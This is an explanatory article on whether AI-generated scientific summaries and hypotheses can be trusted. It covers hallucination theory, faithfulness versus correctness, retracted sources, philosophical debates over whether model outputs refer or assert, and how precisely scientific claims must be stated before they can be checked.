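# Trust in AI-Generated Scientific Summaries and Hypotheses, and Whether Their Claims Can Be Judged True or False

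## What AI summaries and hypotheses are, and how they can go wrong

AI-generated scientific summaries and hypotheses are texts about research written by a language model, a computer program that has learned from an enormous body of text which words tend to follow which. Scientists now use such programs to condense papers, survey whole fields and suggest untested ideas. The results usually read well, so a claim about a drug that the model has made up looks much like a claim based on a careful experiment.

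### How the tools work

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes two main stages in building a language model. In pre-training, developers train the model on billions or trillions of examples. For text, the task is typically to predict each word from the words before it, and when a prediction is wrong, an algorithm slightly adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that set how strongly its parts affect one another. In post-training, developers refine the model using more examples, people's ratings of its answers, and automatic rewards on tasks such as mathematics and coding, where a computer can check the outcome. Once in use, the model generates an answer piece by piece, with each piece depending on the request and what it has already written. Many recent models also write out intermediate steps, a "chain of thought", before they answer.

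A language model can produce an answer without looking anything up. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked three popular models for the title of Kalai's doctoral dissertation. None of the models searched the web, and each gave a different wrong title and a wrong year.

Their explanation starts from a simpler task. Take a pile of plausible statements, half of them valid and half random errors, and sort them. Any language model can do the sorting, because it assigns a probability to every statement: count a statement as valid if its probability is above a certain threshold. Kalai and colleagues then prove that

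err ≥ 2 × err_sort − |V|/|E| − δ

where err is the share of the model's output that is erroneous and err_sort is the share of statements it sorts wrongly. The term |V|/|E| compares the number of valid statements with the number of erroneous ones, and it is tiny when there are many ways to be wrong (a person has one birthday and 364 dates that are not it). The last term, δ, measures a mismatch between the model's probabilities and the frequencies in its training text, and pre-training tends to make it small. So a model that cannot tell true statements of some kind from false ones will also produce false ones, at roughly twice the rate of its sorting mistakes or more. This holds even if every sentence in the training text was true.

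Birthdays follow no pattern, so a model can only get them right if the training text contained them, preferably more than once. If 20% of the birthdays in that text appear exactly once, the theorem predicts errors on at least 20% of birthdays. The details of a scientific reference (authors, year, journal) are much like birthdays, and this is probably part of why models invent references. Post-training could in principle teach a model to answer "I don't know", but Kalai and colleagues point out that most tests of language models give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with a one-in-ten chance of being right therefore earns a tenth of a point on average, while admitting ignorance earns nothing. The theorem covers only the model as it leaves pre-training, so it doesn't predict how often a finished product errs.

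The usual remedy is retrieval, in which the system fetches documents from the web or a database of papers and gives their text to the model along with the question. A user who uploads a paper and asks for a summary does the same thing by hand. In *A Unified Definition of Hallucination*, Liu, Gangal and colleagues (2025) credit retrieval with a large reduction in factual errors, but they also list problems that remain. The model can misread a document, or fail to reconcile documents that conflict with each other or with what it learned in training. Retrieval also gives little help when the answer is not written down anywhere and has to be inferred, as is normally the case for a new hypothesis.

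Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026), an essay based on conversations with ten of the company's researchers and engineers, describes an agent as a system that is built on a language model and has a goal and the tools to pursue it. An agent splits the goal into steps, searches databases, writes and runs code, looks at the results and changes its plan, whereas a plain chatbot just answers a question. The agent's final report can therefore depend on many intermediate sentences that no human has read. Vivek Natarajan, who leads work on Co-Scientist, the company's agent for generating hypotheses, warns in the essay that one made-up claim on page 10 can invalidate an entire output. Some writers also use the term "AI scientist", though not consistently. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (King, 2026) reserves it for systems that also carry out experiments and then revise their hypotheses,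 so a model does not qualify just by writing a research paper.

### Summary, synthesis, hypothesis

An invented example helps distinguish the products of these tools. Doctors at one hospital recruit 400 people over 65 with high blood pressure and give half of them a new drug and the other half a placebo. After twelve weeks, blood pressure has fallen by 10 points more in the drug group. The doctors conclude in their paper that the drug lowers blood pressure in people over 65 by about 10 points.

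A summary condenses one paper. The paper is available, so a reader can compare the two in half an hour.

A synthesis draws on many papers and usually contains claims found in none of them, such as "most trials of this type of drug find a benefit in older patients". Checking that claim requires looking at all the relevant trials, including those the system never fetched. A synthesis can mislead by omitting unfavourable trials, even if every statement in it matches the paper cited beside it.

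A hypothesis, such as that the drug will slow memory loss in people with high blood pressure, can't be checked against a source, because nobody has run the study. Its parts may still have sources. King recounts a case from 1986 in which Don Swanson connected research on fish oil and blood viscosity with research on blood viscosity and Raynaud's syndrome, a disorder of the circulation in fingers and toes. No publication had linked fish oil to the syndrome directly. A reader could look up each of the links Swanson used, but only a study of patients could show whether fish oil affects the syndrome.

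Until that study happens, a hypothesis can at most be plausible. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013) separates two senses of the word. In the probabilistic sense, plausibility is the degree to which a claim seems likely, given what people know before testing it. In the modal sense, a claim is either plausible or not, and a plausible one has passed an initial screening and deserves a closer look. A claim can be plausible in the modal sense but improbable, since a long shot may be well worth an inexpensive experiment. Only the probabilistic sense gives an estimate that can be scored against later results, so it is the one to have in mind when someone calls an AI hypothesis plausible. (When Kalai and colleagues write of "plausible falsehoods", they mean something weaker still, roughly that the text could pass for a real answer.) Google DeepMind's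 essay argues that agents have made ideas easy to generate while testing remains slow and expensive in most fields. If that is right, a growing number of hypotheses will be plausible but untested.

### Two claims in one sentence

Someone who reads in a summary that "the drug lowers blood pressure in people over 65 by about 10 points" comes to believe both that the doctors reported this and that the drug does this. A summary is faithful if it agrees with the text it summarises, whether or not that text is right, while a statement is correct if it agrees with the world.

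We can see how they differ by adding some facts that nobody at the hospital knew. The drug does lower blood pressure in people over 65, but by 5 points. It works just as well in younger adults. It does nothing for people with severe kidney disease, whom the doctors excluded from the trial. Given these facts, four different summary sentences fall into four different categories.

| | Correct | Incorrect |
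|---|---|---|
| **Faithful** | "The drug lowers blood pressure in people over 65." The doctors concluded this, and it is so. | "The drug lowers blood pressure in people over 65 by about 10 points." The doctors concluded this, but the real figure is 5. |
| **Unfaithful** | "The drug lowers blood pressure in adults under 65." The trial included none, but it happens to be so. | "The drug lowers blood pressure in people with severe kidney disease." The trial included none, and it is not so. |

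Checking a sentence against the paper shows which row it belongs in, but not which column. Both sentences in the top row match the doctors' conclusion and both in the bottom row go beyond it, but rereading the paper won't show which sentence in each pair is right. A cautious summariser could use the past tense and write only that pressure fell by 10 points more with the drug in 400 patients at one hospital. That sentence is faithful to the paper and, if the doctors measured honestly, also correct. But most readers want to know about the drug rather than those 400 people, so they will draw the broader conclusion themselves.

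Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues (2021), in *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models*, give a test for the claim about the source. A sentence *s* is attributable to a passage *P* if an ordinary hearer would agree to "According to *P*, *s*". The wording need not match. For example, if a passage gives George Harrison's date of birth and the month his first solo album came out, the hearer can work out his age at the time, so the sentence that he was 25 when it came out is attributable. Rashkin and colleagues deliberately do not judge whether the sentence is factual. They assume the source is worth citing and leave its quality to other methods.

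That assumption matters because trials at a single hospital tend to report larger benefits than trials across several. The systematic review *Extension of the Composite Quality Score (CQS) as an appraisal tool* combined two earlier analyses, covering 292 trials, and put the overestimate at 22%. The single-hospital trials were also smaller, and in one of the two analyses the difference was no longer statistically significant after adjustment for size, so the number of patients may matter more than the number of hospitals. Either way, a paper like the invented one is a likely place to find an inflated figure, and even a perfect summary will repeat it.

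The gap can be wider outside medicine. *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences* (2026) reports attempts to replicate 274 positive findings from 164 papers, using data not used in the original studies. By the most common measure, a statistically significant result with the same pattern, 49.3% of the papers replicated. Other measures gave rates from 28.6% to 74.8%. The typical effect shrank from a correlation of 0.25 to one of 0.10. A failed replication does not prove the original wrong, because the new study may have missed a real effect or differed in some way that mattered. Still, a model could have summarised all 164 papers accurately and left its readers with many doubtful beliefs.

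AI systems may also rely on papers that journals have retracted, or formally withdrawn. *Officially corrected errors persist in AI training data* (2026) estimates that one collection of scientific papers for training language models contains about 12,000 retracted papers. In 79% of a checked sample, nothing in the collection mentioned the retraction. For *Do Large Language Models know Which Published Articles have been Retracted?* (2026), Thelwall gave three models, without web access, the titles and abstracts of 161 prominent retracted articles. In more than 80% of cases, the models answered that the article had not been retracted. A system that searches the web has a better chance of finding a retraction, provided it checks for one. Even then, it may retrieve a later paper that relies on the retracted one. Of 397 retracted papers looked up in a citation index for the first study, 212 had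 received at least one new citation a year or more after the retraction.

Researchers disagree about "unfaithful but correct" claims, which are true but absent from the source, because they disagree about what a summary is for. In *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization*, Maynez, Narayan and colleagues (2020) had people mark up one-sentence summaries of 500 BBC news articles. One article about a London mayoral race never gave the year of the election, but a model's summary correctly added "2016", as did the human journalist's. Maynez and colleagues accept such additions if they are true and improve the summary, although over 90% of those made by the models of that time were false. Their position seems reasonable for news but is harder to accept in science, because a paper's authority comes from the work its authors did. If a summary of a drug trial adds that the drug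 works in younger adults, a reader will credit the trial with evidence it does not contain, and may cite it for that claim.

### What counts as a hallucination

A model's inventions are usually called "hallucinations", but papers define the term differently. The *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation* (2022) treats hallucination as the opposite of faithfulness, so anything the source does not support counts. *FaithBench* (2024), a collection of test cases for summaries, takes the same approach and notes that even a true statement can therefore be a hallucination. If a passage states that water has a smell, for example, the summary "water is odorless" counts as one. Kalai and colleagues define a hallucination as a plausible falsehood, so the same summary would not count because it is true.

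Liu and colleagues try to bring these uses under one definition. An evaluator first chooses a reference world *W*, which may be a single document or the facts at large, then decides which part of it the model could see and adopts a policy *P* for cases where sources conflict. Each small claim *c* in the model's output is then true, false or unknown relative to *W* and *P*, and the output contains a hallucination if at least one claim is false. This clears up a good deal, but it changes whether some claims count as hallucinations. If *W* is the hospital's paper, the sentence about adults under 65 is unknown rather than false, so it is not a hallucination by this definition. Maynez and colleagues would call it an "extrinsic" hallucination, which adds to the source, as opposed to an "intrinsic" one, which misrepresents what the source says.

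For scientific text, it is more useful to define a hallucination narrowly, as content that neither the model's sources nor the facts support. The standard example is a reference to a paper that does not exist. *The Gray Zone of Faithfulness* (2025) labels a similar category "fabricated", which excludes sentences that go beyond the document but are supported by outside knowledge. Hallucinations in this sense belong in the bottom right-hand cell of the table. The inflated 10 points do not belong there, because the doctors did report them, so a reader who looks only for hallucinations will miss that error.

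### Trust, and what could justify it

Few readers check every sentence of a summary, because a summary is meant to save them that work. Epistemic trust is accepting a claim because of where it comes from, without checking it oneself. Philosophers usually distinguish trust from reliance, which means acting on a source's output because it usually works, without treating the source as answerable for it. *An Overview of Trust and Some Key Epistemological Applications* (Dormandy, 2020) repeats the stock example of Immanuel Kant, whose walks were allegedly so punctual that his neighbours could set their clocks by him. They relied on Kant, but they would have had no reason to feel betrayed if he had overslept, because he had made no commitment to them. Whether a language model can be answerable for anything is open to dispute, and so is the prior question of whether its sentences mean anything that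 could be true or false.

If AI-generated claims can be true or false, researchers still have to find out how often they are true. They can't compare a sentence with the world directly, so they use indirect tests. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that even a fact-check against a database only tests agreement with another chosen reference. Researchers compare summaries with the original papers, which bears on the rows of the table, and compare syntheses with reviews by experts, who can also be wrong. For hypotheses, they can have people or models forecast results before anyone knows them, or run the experiments. Studies of readers instead test what people come to believe after reading an AI summary and how well they think they understand it. Surveys and audits of published papers help show how much scientists already rely on these tools and which errors have reached publication.

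## Whether machine-written sentences can be true or false

A sentence is truth-evaluable if its meaning is definite enough for it to be true or false of the world. "The drug lowers blood pressure in people over 65" is truth-evaluable when a doctor writes it. Some philosophers and linguists deny that the same sentence is truth-evaluable when a language model produces it, because they think the model's words have no meaning of their own. *On the referential capacity of language models*, by Baggio and Murphy, gives the example of a model that writes a biography of the Italian mathematician Giuseppe Peano and gets some of it wrong. If the name "Peano" in that text doesn't refer to anyone, we can't call any of the biography's claims about Peano true or false. Baggio and Murphy point out that the same applies to AI summaries of papers and AI hypotheses.

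### The sceptical argument

The argument turns on reference, the relation between a word and the thing it stands for.

1. A language model learns from strings of symbols. It never sees, touches or measures the things that people use those symbols to talk about.
2. Strings alone don't settle what they stand for.
3. So nothing ties the model's words to things, and the words refer to nothing.
4. A sentence is true or false because of how the things it mentions are. If its words refer to nothing, it is neither.

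In 2020, Emily Bender and Alexander Koller published an influential version of the argument that a model cannot learn meaning from form alone. As *Beyond Hooking Onto the World* (2026) recounts, they defined form as the observable side of language, such as marks or bytes, and meaning as a relation between form and something outside language, especially what a speaker intends to communicate.

The second step is hard to deny. Grindrod (2024), in *Large language models and linguistic intentionality*, imagines a model trained on a sophisticated artificial language whose words refer to nothing. The model would plausibly still learn to predict the next word well, so success at that task can't be what gives words their reference.

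### A word's history

Mandelkern and Linzen (2024), in *Do Language Models’ Words Refer?*, accept that bare strings refer to nothing but deny that a model's training text consists of bare strings. They adapt a story from the philosopher Hilary Putnam. At a picnic, you notice that some ants have left a trail in the sand that looks like the sentence "Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete". Your friend Luke, who is taking a logic class, then texts you the same sentence. Luke's message is false, since Kurt Gödel proved this, but the trail isn't, because the ants haven't said anything. Mandelkern and Linzen ask whether a sentence produced by a language model is more like Luke's message or the trail.

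Luke's word would refer to Peano even if Luke knew nothing substantial about Peano. Suppose Luke first saw the name a moment ago, in an article consisting of that one mistaken sentence. His only substantial belief about Peano is then false, and it fits Gödel instead. His message is still about Peano. If Luke used "Peano" to mean whoever proved the theorem, his message would be true, but it is plainly false.

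Mandelkern and Linzen take their explanation from Saul Kripke, who argued that a name refers through a chain of use. Some people called Peano "Peano", others picked the name up from them, and the chain eventually reached the article and Luke. Putnam made a similar point about substances by imagining a Twin Earth where the liquid in the rivers looks and behaves like water but has a different chemical composition, XYZ. Before anyone knew chemistry, people on the two planets had the same beliefs about what they called "water". Yet our word referred to H2O and theirs to XYZ, because those were the liquids each community had been using the word for. The view that reference depends partly on facts outside the speaker's head is called externalism.

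A model's training text comes from people whose words were already linked to their referents by chains of use. If the model's use of "Peano" continues such a chain, it refers to Peano, and the model's isolation doesn't prevent this any more than Luke's ignorance does. Mandelkern and Linzen add the case of Izzy, who has lived since birth in a sensory deprivation chamber and can communicate only through a text screen. Izzy learns to exchange fairly normal messages, including one about Peano. They expect most people would accept that Izzy is referring to Peano.

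They don't claim to have proved that models refer. They dispute the inference from "only strings" to "no reference", and leave open whether a model belongs to a speech community in the way that continuing a chain requires. Belonging might take an intention to use words as others do. They think this intention could be very modest, like one a small child has without being able to describe it, but they don't settle whether models have even that.

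### Whether history is enough

In a direct reply, *Language Models and Externalism* (2025), Ostertag argues that history can't explain reference by itself. To explain why one thing happened rather than another, we need to cite something that made the difference. If only John had untreated syphilis, that helps explain why he developed paresis, a late complication of the disease, and José and Maryan didn't. In the same way, the history of "water" explains why it refers to H2O rather than XYZ, because there was no XYZ around. But it doesn't explain why "water" refers to H2O rather than oxygen. Every sample of H2O that anyone ever called "water" contained oxygen, so both are equally part of the word's history.

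Ostertag considers whether ordinary speakers might escape this by deferring to chemists, who use "water" for pure H2O and not for pure oxygen. But chemists also use the word when they ask for a glass of drinking water, and even in the laboratory what they count as water varies with the experiment. Ordinary speakers would have to defer to only the right uses, and it is hard to see how they could do so without the beliefs and abilities that a purely historical account leaves out. *Beyond Hooking Onto the World* raises a related worry, that the appeal to history makes reference look too thin, as if it were only a connection from the output back through the training data to an object.

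The oxygen problem is a real problem for theories of reference, but it doesn't count against language models in particular. It concerns how "water" came to mean water, which happened long before anyone built a model. A sceptic about models would have to show that the chain of reference fails at the last link, between human text and machine output.

Ostertag's other objection does concern that link. Kripke held that people who pick up a name must intend to use it with the same reference as the person they heard it from. Someone who names a dog after Fidel Castro has no such intention, so the dog's name doesn't refer to the Cuban leader. Ostertag accepts that models' output could in principle refer if models can have such intentions, or if reference doesn't require them, but he doubts that either condition holds. Mandelkern and Linzen leave open much of what Ostertag doubts, so the two sides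 are closer than they first appear.

Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, give intentions a bigger role. In their example, Sita sees something caught in a window, takes it for a flying mammal and says "A bat is stuck in the window". Everyone else can see that it is a cricket bat and assumes she means that. Hattiangadi and Schoubye expect most people to judge that what Sita said was false. If so, her intention settled what "bat" meant, even though the context suggested a cricket bat. They argue that models have no such intentions, so nothing settles what their ambiguous words mean. They extend the argument to pronouns, to words like "tall" that need a standard of comparison, and finally to all words, because any string of sounds or letters could belong to endlessly many possible languages.

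Mandelkern and Linzen had already discussed a similar case, "Kim won't eat the kiwi". They answer that the surrounding sentences usually show whether the kiwi is a fruit or a bird, and that a model's internal representations of an ambiguous word also form separate clusters for its different senses. Sita's case shows that a speaker's intention can override context, but context may still settle the meaning when there is no such intention. In a summary of a trial that measured proteins in blood plasma, "plasma" means the liquid part of blood, whoever or whatever wrote it. The argument is stronger for a phrase like "a high dose", where the context may leave several readings open, although human authors often leave them open too.

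Even Hattiangadi and Schoubye allow that people can use a model's output to acquire true beliefs and knowledge. Their conclusion is about what the output literally means, and they don't advise against reading it.

### Meaning in the mind

Baggio and Murphy object to externalism on different grounds. They say chains of use might work for names and words for natural kinds, but it is unclear what "democracy" or "mathematics" would trace back to. Words like "here" and "us" are also a problem because they depend on a speaker who has a location and belongs to a group. If a model's summary copies "our patients" from a paper, the phrase can't mean the model's patients.

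Their deeper objection is that words never refer by themselves. As internalists, they hold that a word works more like an instruction to the mind to call up concepts and combine them, and that people then use words to refer. The ants' trail and Luke's message give a reader's language faculty the same kind of data, and differ only in what the reader then infers about Luke. On their view, a model lacks the mental structures that connect human language with the world, so its text can be true or false only relative to its readers' judgements.

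Baggio and Murphy imagine a model trained only on ant trails that happen to spell English sentences. They think its output would obviously have no philosophical significance, however fluent. But externalists can agree, because ant trails have no history of reference for the model to inherit, so the example gives no reason to prefer internalism.

Their position is also in some tension, because they worry that sceptics such as Bender and Koller leave the truth of machine text to competing interpreters, yet they too make it depend on readers. Their proposed solution is to speak of what a text is about. If an AI system summarises articles on electrons, its summary is about electrons, just as a person's would be, even if neither the system nor its words can refer to them. That seems to be enough for someone checking the summary, who can ask whether a sentence in it would be true if a physicist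 had written it. Competent readers of English will mostly agree on what the sentence would then mean.

### Borrowing a language

Because the question is about words, Grindrod turns to two theories of how words get their meaning. Many philosophers start instead from theories of how mental states get their meaning, then ask whether a model's internal states qualify. Grindrod thinks those are the wrong theories to start from.

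The first comes from Gareth Evans, who described the use of a name as a shared practice with producers and consumers. Producers deal directly with whatever bears the name and add information about it. Consumers draw on that information, as we all do when we talk about Aristotle. On this view a model is only ever a consumer, but consumers still use names in the full sense. Grindrod points to experiments in which models without special training for the task could classify names in sentences as referring to people, places or organisations, which is the sort of information a naming practice contains. Evans also required speakers to intend to join a particular practice. Grindrod drops this requirement, which a sceptic could reasonably question.

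In Ruth Millikan's theory, words and sentences can have meaning without a mental state accompanying each use. People keep reproducing a word or a type of sentence because it does something useful for both speaker and hearer. A statement's function is to give the hearer a true belief, which it does by corresponding to a possible state of affairs, much as a honeybee's dance corresponds to the presence of nectar. A particular sentence gets its meaning from its place in that line of reproduction. The ants' trail has no such place because it resembles English by coincidence, but Grindrod argues that a model's sentence does, because the past usefulness of its words helps explain why the model produced them.

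A crude program that chose each word based only on the previous word would also copy human usage. Grindrod replies that such a program would capture very little of why people use words as they do, whereas a large model captures a great deal. That may be right, but it suggests that meaningfulness is a matter of degree.

Coelho Mollo and Millière, in *The Vector Grounding Problem*, take up the question about internal states that Grindrod sets aside. A model converts text into vectors, which are long lists of numbers, and computes with those. Stevan Harnad had asked how the symbols inside older computer programs could have meaning that didn't come from human interpreters, and Coelho Mollo and Millière ask the same about vectors. They propose two conditions for an internal state to represent something in the world:

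- The state carries information about that thing, perhaps through a long and indirect chain.
- Evolution, learning or training selected the state because carrying this information helped the system succeed.

Text can satisfy the first condition because people who live in the world wrote it. For the second, Coelho Mollo and Millière appeal mainly to fine-tuning, in which developers can reward accurate answers. This tends to preserve internal states that track the facts. More tentatively, they suggest that predicting text may sometimes be enough. Models trained only on the moves of a board game can develop internal states that track the position on the board, because this helps them predict the next move. On this account, cameras and robot bodies are neither necessary nor sufficient, because what matters is why training preserved a given state.

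Grindrod objected in 2024 that fine-tuning was a fairly marginal step, so it would be odd if it determined whether a model's output had meaning. The objection has weakened because fine-tuning has since become much more central to what models can do. A harder problem, which Coelho Mollo and Millière take seriously, is that a model's internal states may not match human concepts at all. The word "inflammation" in a summary could then have its ordinary public meaning, which is what a reader would check, while the state that produced it tracked something slightly different.

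### Meaning without assertion

To assert something is to put it forward as true. Williams and Bayne (2024), in *Chatting with Bots*, mention someone who says "N'djamena is the capital of Chad" to test a microphone. The sentence is meaningful and true, but the speaker hasn't asserted it. Likewise, a doctor who says "if this drug lowers blood pressure, it will prevent strokes" asserts neither half of the sentence, though each half can be true or false. A sentence can therefore be true without being asserted, so even if a model can't assert anything, its sentences could still be true.

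Whether models can assert still matters, because people usually learn from one another by taking someone's word. Williams and Bayne find good reasons on both sides. Developers train chatbots to be informative. Chatbots also switch between stating facts and telling stories, and they can defend or withdraw what they said when challenged. But they may lack understanding, beliefs, intentions and a grasp of their listeners' minds. Patrick Butlin and Emanuel Viebahn add that an asserter must be open to sanction, which means among other things that losing credibility is bad for it. They describe a thermometer that recalibrates itself after enough complaints. It responds to feedback, but losing credibility isn't bad for it, and it doesn't seem to assert anything.

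One compromise treats a chatbot as a proxy, like a child whose father sends her to buy flour. Williams and Bayne reply that usually nobody stands behind a chatbot's particular sentence as the father stands behind the child's request. Another compromise treats the conversation as make-believe, but that puts chatbots on the same level as calculators. Williams and Bayne prefer to call chatbots "proto-asserters". A toddler who answers "zoo!" when asked about her day is doing something like asserting, with only some of an adult's abilities. Chatbots have a different mixture of these abilities. For instance, Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark found patterns of activity inside two models that tracked whether a statement was true. Shifting that activity could make the models treat false statements as true and true ones as false, which looks at least somewhat like belief.

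Almotahari (2025), in *Cooperative Speech, Semantic Competence, and AI*, rejects the idea that chatbots can make "quasi-assertions". Defenders of this idea grant that a model may have no real beliefs or intentions but say that its statements pass on knowledge in fundamentally the same way as ours. If an airport announcement informs passengers equally well whether an employee or a computer makes it, they see no reason to call only one of them an assertion. Almotahari answers that when human assertion works as it should, the speaker has "discursive respect" for the hearer, a disposition to give proper weight to what the hearer wants from the conversation and act accordingly. Such respect calls for respect in return. You owe a person an explanation or an apology if you walk off while they are in mid-sentence, but you owe a chatbot nothing if you close the tab. Almotahari concludes that chatbots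 don't have discursive respect for us, and so can't assert or quasi-assert.

This is a fairly persuasive case that a chatbot can't give its word, but it has less bearing on whether the chatbot's answers are any good. Being disposed to answer the reader's question correctly doesn't obviously require the kind of vulnerability that would make it wrong to be rude to the chatbot. Almotahari allows that we might gain knowledge from models as we do from reliable clocks or animal signals, and a clock can show the wrong time without asserting anything.

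Almotahari also uses the argument against Mandelkern and Linzen. If models can't cooperate in conversation, they aren't members of a linguistic community, and their words can't inherit reference through membership. Mandelkern and Linzen mention a possible answer from Harvey Lederman and Kyle Mahowald, who argue that models' words refer even without membership, because the models are causally sensitive to whether their training data are intelligible.

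### The "bullshit" charge

In *ChatGPT is bullshit*, Hicks, Humphries and Slater (2024) argue that ChatGPT's output is at least "soft" bullshit, which they define as speech produced without concern for truth. Their reasons are that the program has no such concern and that its makers designed it to produce text that looks capable of truth. They take this technical sense of "bullshit" from the philosopher Harry Frankfurt. A liar keeps track of the truth in order to hide it, while a bullshitter doesn't care what the truth is. They reserve "hard" bullshit for cases where the speaker also tries to mislead people about what he or she is up to.

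Frankfurt says, in a passage quoted in Language Log's *ChatGPT is bullshit*, that bullshit need not be false. A summary could therefore be bullshit even if every sentence in it is true. Calling model output bullshit also fits poorly with the claim that the output is meaningless, since a meaningless string has no truth for anyone to be indifferent to.

How far the charge of indifference to truth holds depends on how a model is trained. *The Polite Liar* (2025) traces the indifference to the reward and argues that any process rewarded for sounding convincing regardless of accuracy produces "bullshit without bullshitter". But developers also reward accuracy. Even the scoring that Kalai and colleagues criticise gives credit for correct answers, though it scores a falsehood the same as an admission of ignorance. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) introduces a "Bullshit Index" to measure how indifferent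 a model is, so researchers can test the charge on each model rather than assume it holds for all of them.

Almotahari suspects that even "bullshitter" is too charitable, because a human bullshitter at least understands that truth matters to what people say. *Chatbot apologies* (2025) raises the separate difficulty that indifference to truth is the wrong complaint against an apology, since we don't expect apologies to track the truth as statements should. Hypotheses fall between statements and apologies. A researcher can propose a hypothesis without believing it, as long as it deserves a test, whereas a summary fails if it ignores what the paper says, since reporting that is its only purpose.

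### What a reader can supply

The views have different consequences for the two sentences about the invented blood-pressure drug.

| View | Summary: "The drug lowers blood pressure in people over 65" | Hypothesis: "The drug will slow memory loss in people with high blood pressure" |
|---|---|---|
| Externalism (Mandelkern and Linzen) | True or false as it stands, if the model's words continue the chain that runs through the doctors' paper to the drug. | True or false before anyone runs the study, because familiar words can keep their reference in a new sentence. |
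| Meaning requires intentions (Hattiangadi and Schoubye) | Literally meaningless, though a reader may still learn something true from it. | Meaningless until a researcher decides what to test. |
| Internalism (Baggio and Murphy) | About the drug, and true or false as readers understand it. | The same, so researchers must agree on a reading before they test it. |
| Borrowed language (Grindrod) | Meaningful, with the doctors as producers and the model as a consumer. | Meaningful, but if the model coined a name for a new protein, the name would have no producers yet. |
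| Vector grounding (Coelho Mollo and Millière) | Grounded if training selected internal states for tracking such facts. | Grounded only through what the model learned from other questions, since nobody could reward the right answer to this one. |
| Proto-assertion (Williams and Bayne) | Something short of a person's word, though the reader can ask the chatbot to defend it. | Little changes, because proposing a hypothesis isn't asserting it. |
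| No assertion (Almotahari) | Comparable to an instrument reading, and worth as much as the instrument is reliable. | A suggestion with nobody's word behind it. |
| Indifference to truth (Hicks and colleagues) | Possibly true, but the program had no concern for whether it was. | Possibly worth testing, and the experiment doesn't depend on the proposer's motives. |

When a machine-written sentence lacks something that one of these views requires for meaning or assertion, a reader can often supply it. A researcher who understands the summary sentence and puts it in an article uses it with her own intentions, and her colleagues can hold her responsible for it. The sentence is then meaningful and asserted on any of these views.

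Repeating the sentence may not be enough. Hattiangadi and Schoubye describe a second case in which Sita overhears the remark about the bat, doesn't know which kind of bat the speaker meant, and reports that someone said a bat is stuck in the window. What she has reported depends on the original speaker's intention. If a researcher passes on a model's claim that patients "improved" without deciding what improvement means, there may be no original intention to settle what the claim means. Technical terms are less of a problem, because the researcher can defer to experts instead of the model. Putnam noted that people who can't tell an elm from a beech still refer to elms when they say "elm".

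It would be strange, though, if a sentence could be true or false only once someone had read it. If a made-up claim in an agent's unread intermediate work became false only when someone opened the file, it would be hard to say what was wrong with the claim before then. A sceptic can reply that it was defective all along, in the sense that any competent reader would have taken it to say something false. For anyone checking the agent's work, that is much the same as calling it false.

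A researcher who adopts the model's claim as her own doesn't add evidence for it either. If she repeats that the drug works in people with severe kidney disease, she has asserted it, but the trial still included no such patients.

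## What a scientific sentence must specify before it can be checked

A sentence can be meaningful and still be too loose to check. J. L. Austin's example was "France is hexagonal". Everyone understands it, and it is good enough for a child drawing a map, but not for a surveyor. Austin thought it was a rough description, neither true nor false. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Assertion*, philosophers since David Lewis have commonly held that context sets the standard of precision, so the sentence can be true by one standard and false by another.

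"The drug lowers blood pressure by about 10 points" doesn't specify whether a fall of 8 points counts as "about 10". Someone has to decide how close counts before checking the sentence, which also leaves other details unspecified. A useful test is whether you can name, before looking at the results, one that would show the sentence is false. Splitting a text into atomic facts doesn't solve this problem, since "the drug lowers blood pressure" is already about as small as a claim can get.

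### What has to be fixed

Reviewers of medical evidence have a standard list of what to specify. According to *Guidance to best tools and practices for systematic reviews*, a review's protocol should state in advance the population, the intervention, the comparator (what the other patients get) and the outcome. Otherwise the reviewers could look at the results and then choose the outcome on which the treatment did best.

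Mohammadi, Gaur and Ferraro (2026), in *Experiments or Outcomes?*, use the example "Drinking one extra glass of water per day reduces blood pressure". A trial in which people drank extra litres seems relevant but doesn't test a claim about one glass. Language models often miss such mismatches. Mohammadi and colleagues asked five models whether scientific claims were feasible, first with no evidence and then with descriptions of experiments but not their results. On one set of claims, four of the five did worse with the descriptions, including Gemini 2.5 Pro, which fell from 67% correct to 53%. The models tended to rely on whether the experiment and the claim shared a topic, even when the dose, outcome or control group didn't match.

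The table uses the sentence about the invented blood-pressure drug to show what each item on the list is for. Each version rules out an excuse that the previous one allowed. The dose and the place of measurement are new details, which we can suppose the doctors gave in their paper. Systolic pressure is the higher of the two numbers in a reading.

| Version | What a defender could still say after a disappointing trial |
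|---|---|
| "The drug lowers blood pressure." | They were the wrong patients. |
| "The drug lowers blood pressure in people over 65 who have high blood pressure and no severe kidney disease." | The dose was too small. |
| "In these people, 20 mg of the drug a day lowers blood pressure." | Pressure did fall (though it fell just as much on a placebo). |
| "… lowers blood pressure more than a placebo does." | The clinic readings were no better, but the readings at home were. |
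| "… lowers average systolic pressure, measured in the clinic, more than a placebo does." | The trial was too short. |
| "… does so within twelve weeks." | The drug did beat the placebo, if only by 1 point. |
| "In people over 65 who have high blood pressure and no severe kidney disease, 20 mg of the drug a day for twelve weeks lowers average systolic pressure, measured in the clinic, by 8 to 12 points more than a placebo does." | Something went wrong in the trial. |

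Suppose a large trial in such patients finds a difference of 5 points, with a 95% confidence interval (roughly, the range in which the true effect plausibly lies) of 4 to 6. The last version is then false, unless something went wrong in the trial, which no wording of the claim can rule out. But the same trial supports the first version, so whether the original summary was right depends on which version we take it to mean.

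A page of sentences like the last one would be tedious to read, and a summary can often leave the missing details in the paper, where a reader can find them. If the paper lacks those details, the summariser can't add them without inventing them. Missing details are a bigger problem in a new hypothesis, because there may be no paper in which to look up the dose or the outcome.

A treatment that halves a risk might cut it from 2% to 1% or from 40% to 20%. For this reason, *Core GRADE 2* (Guyatt, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), part of the guidance for a widely used system of rating medical evidence called GRADE, recommends reporting absolute differences. It also distinguishes whether there is any effect from whether the effect reaches the "minimal important difference", the smallest change that patients would regard as important. For example, a fall of 1 point could be real but too small to matter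 to patients.

### Why generics are the hard case

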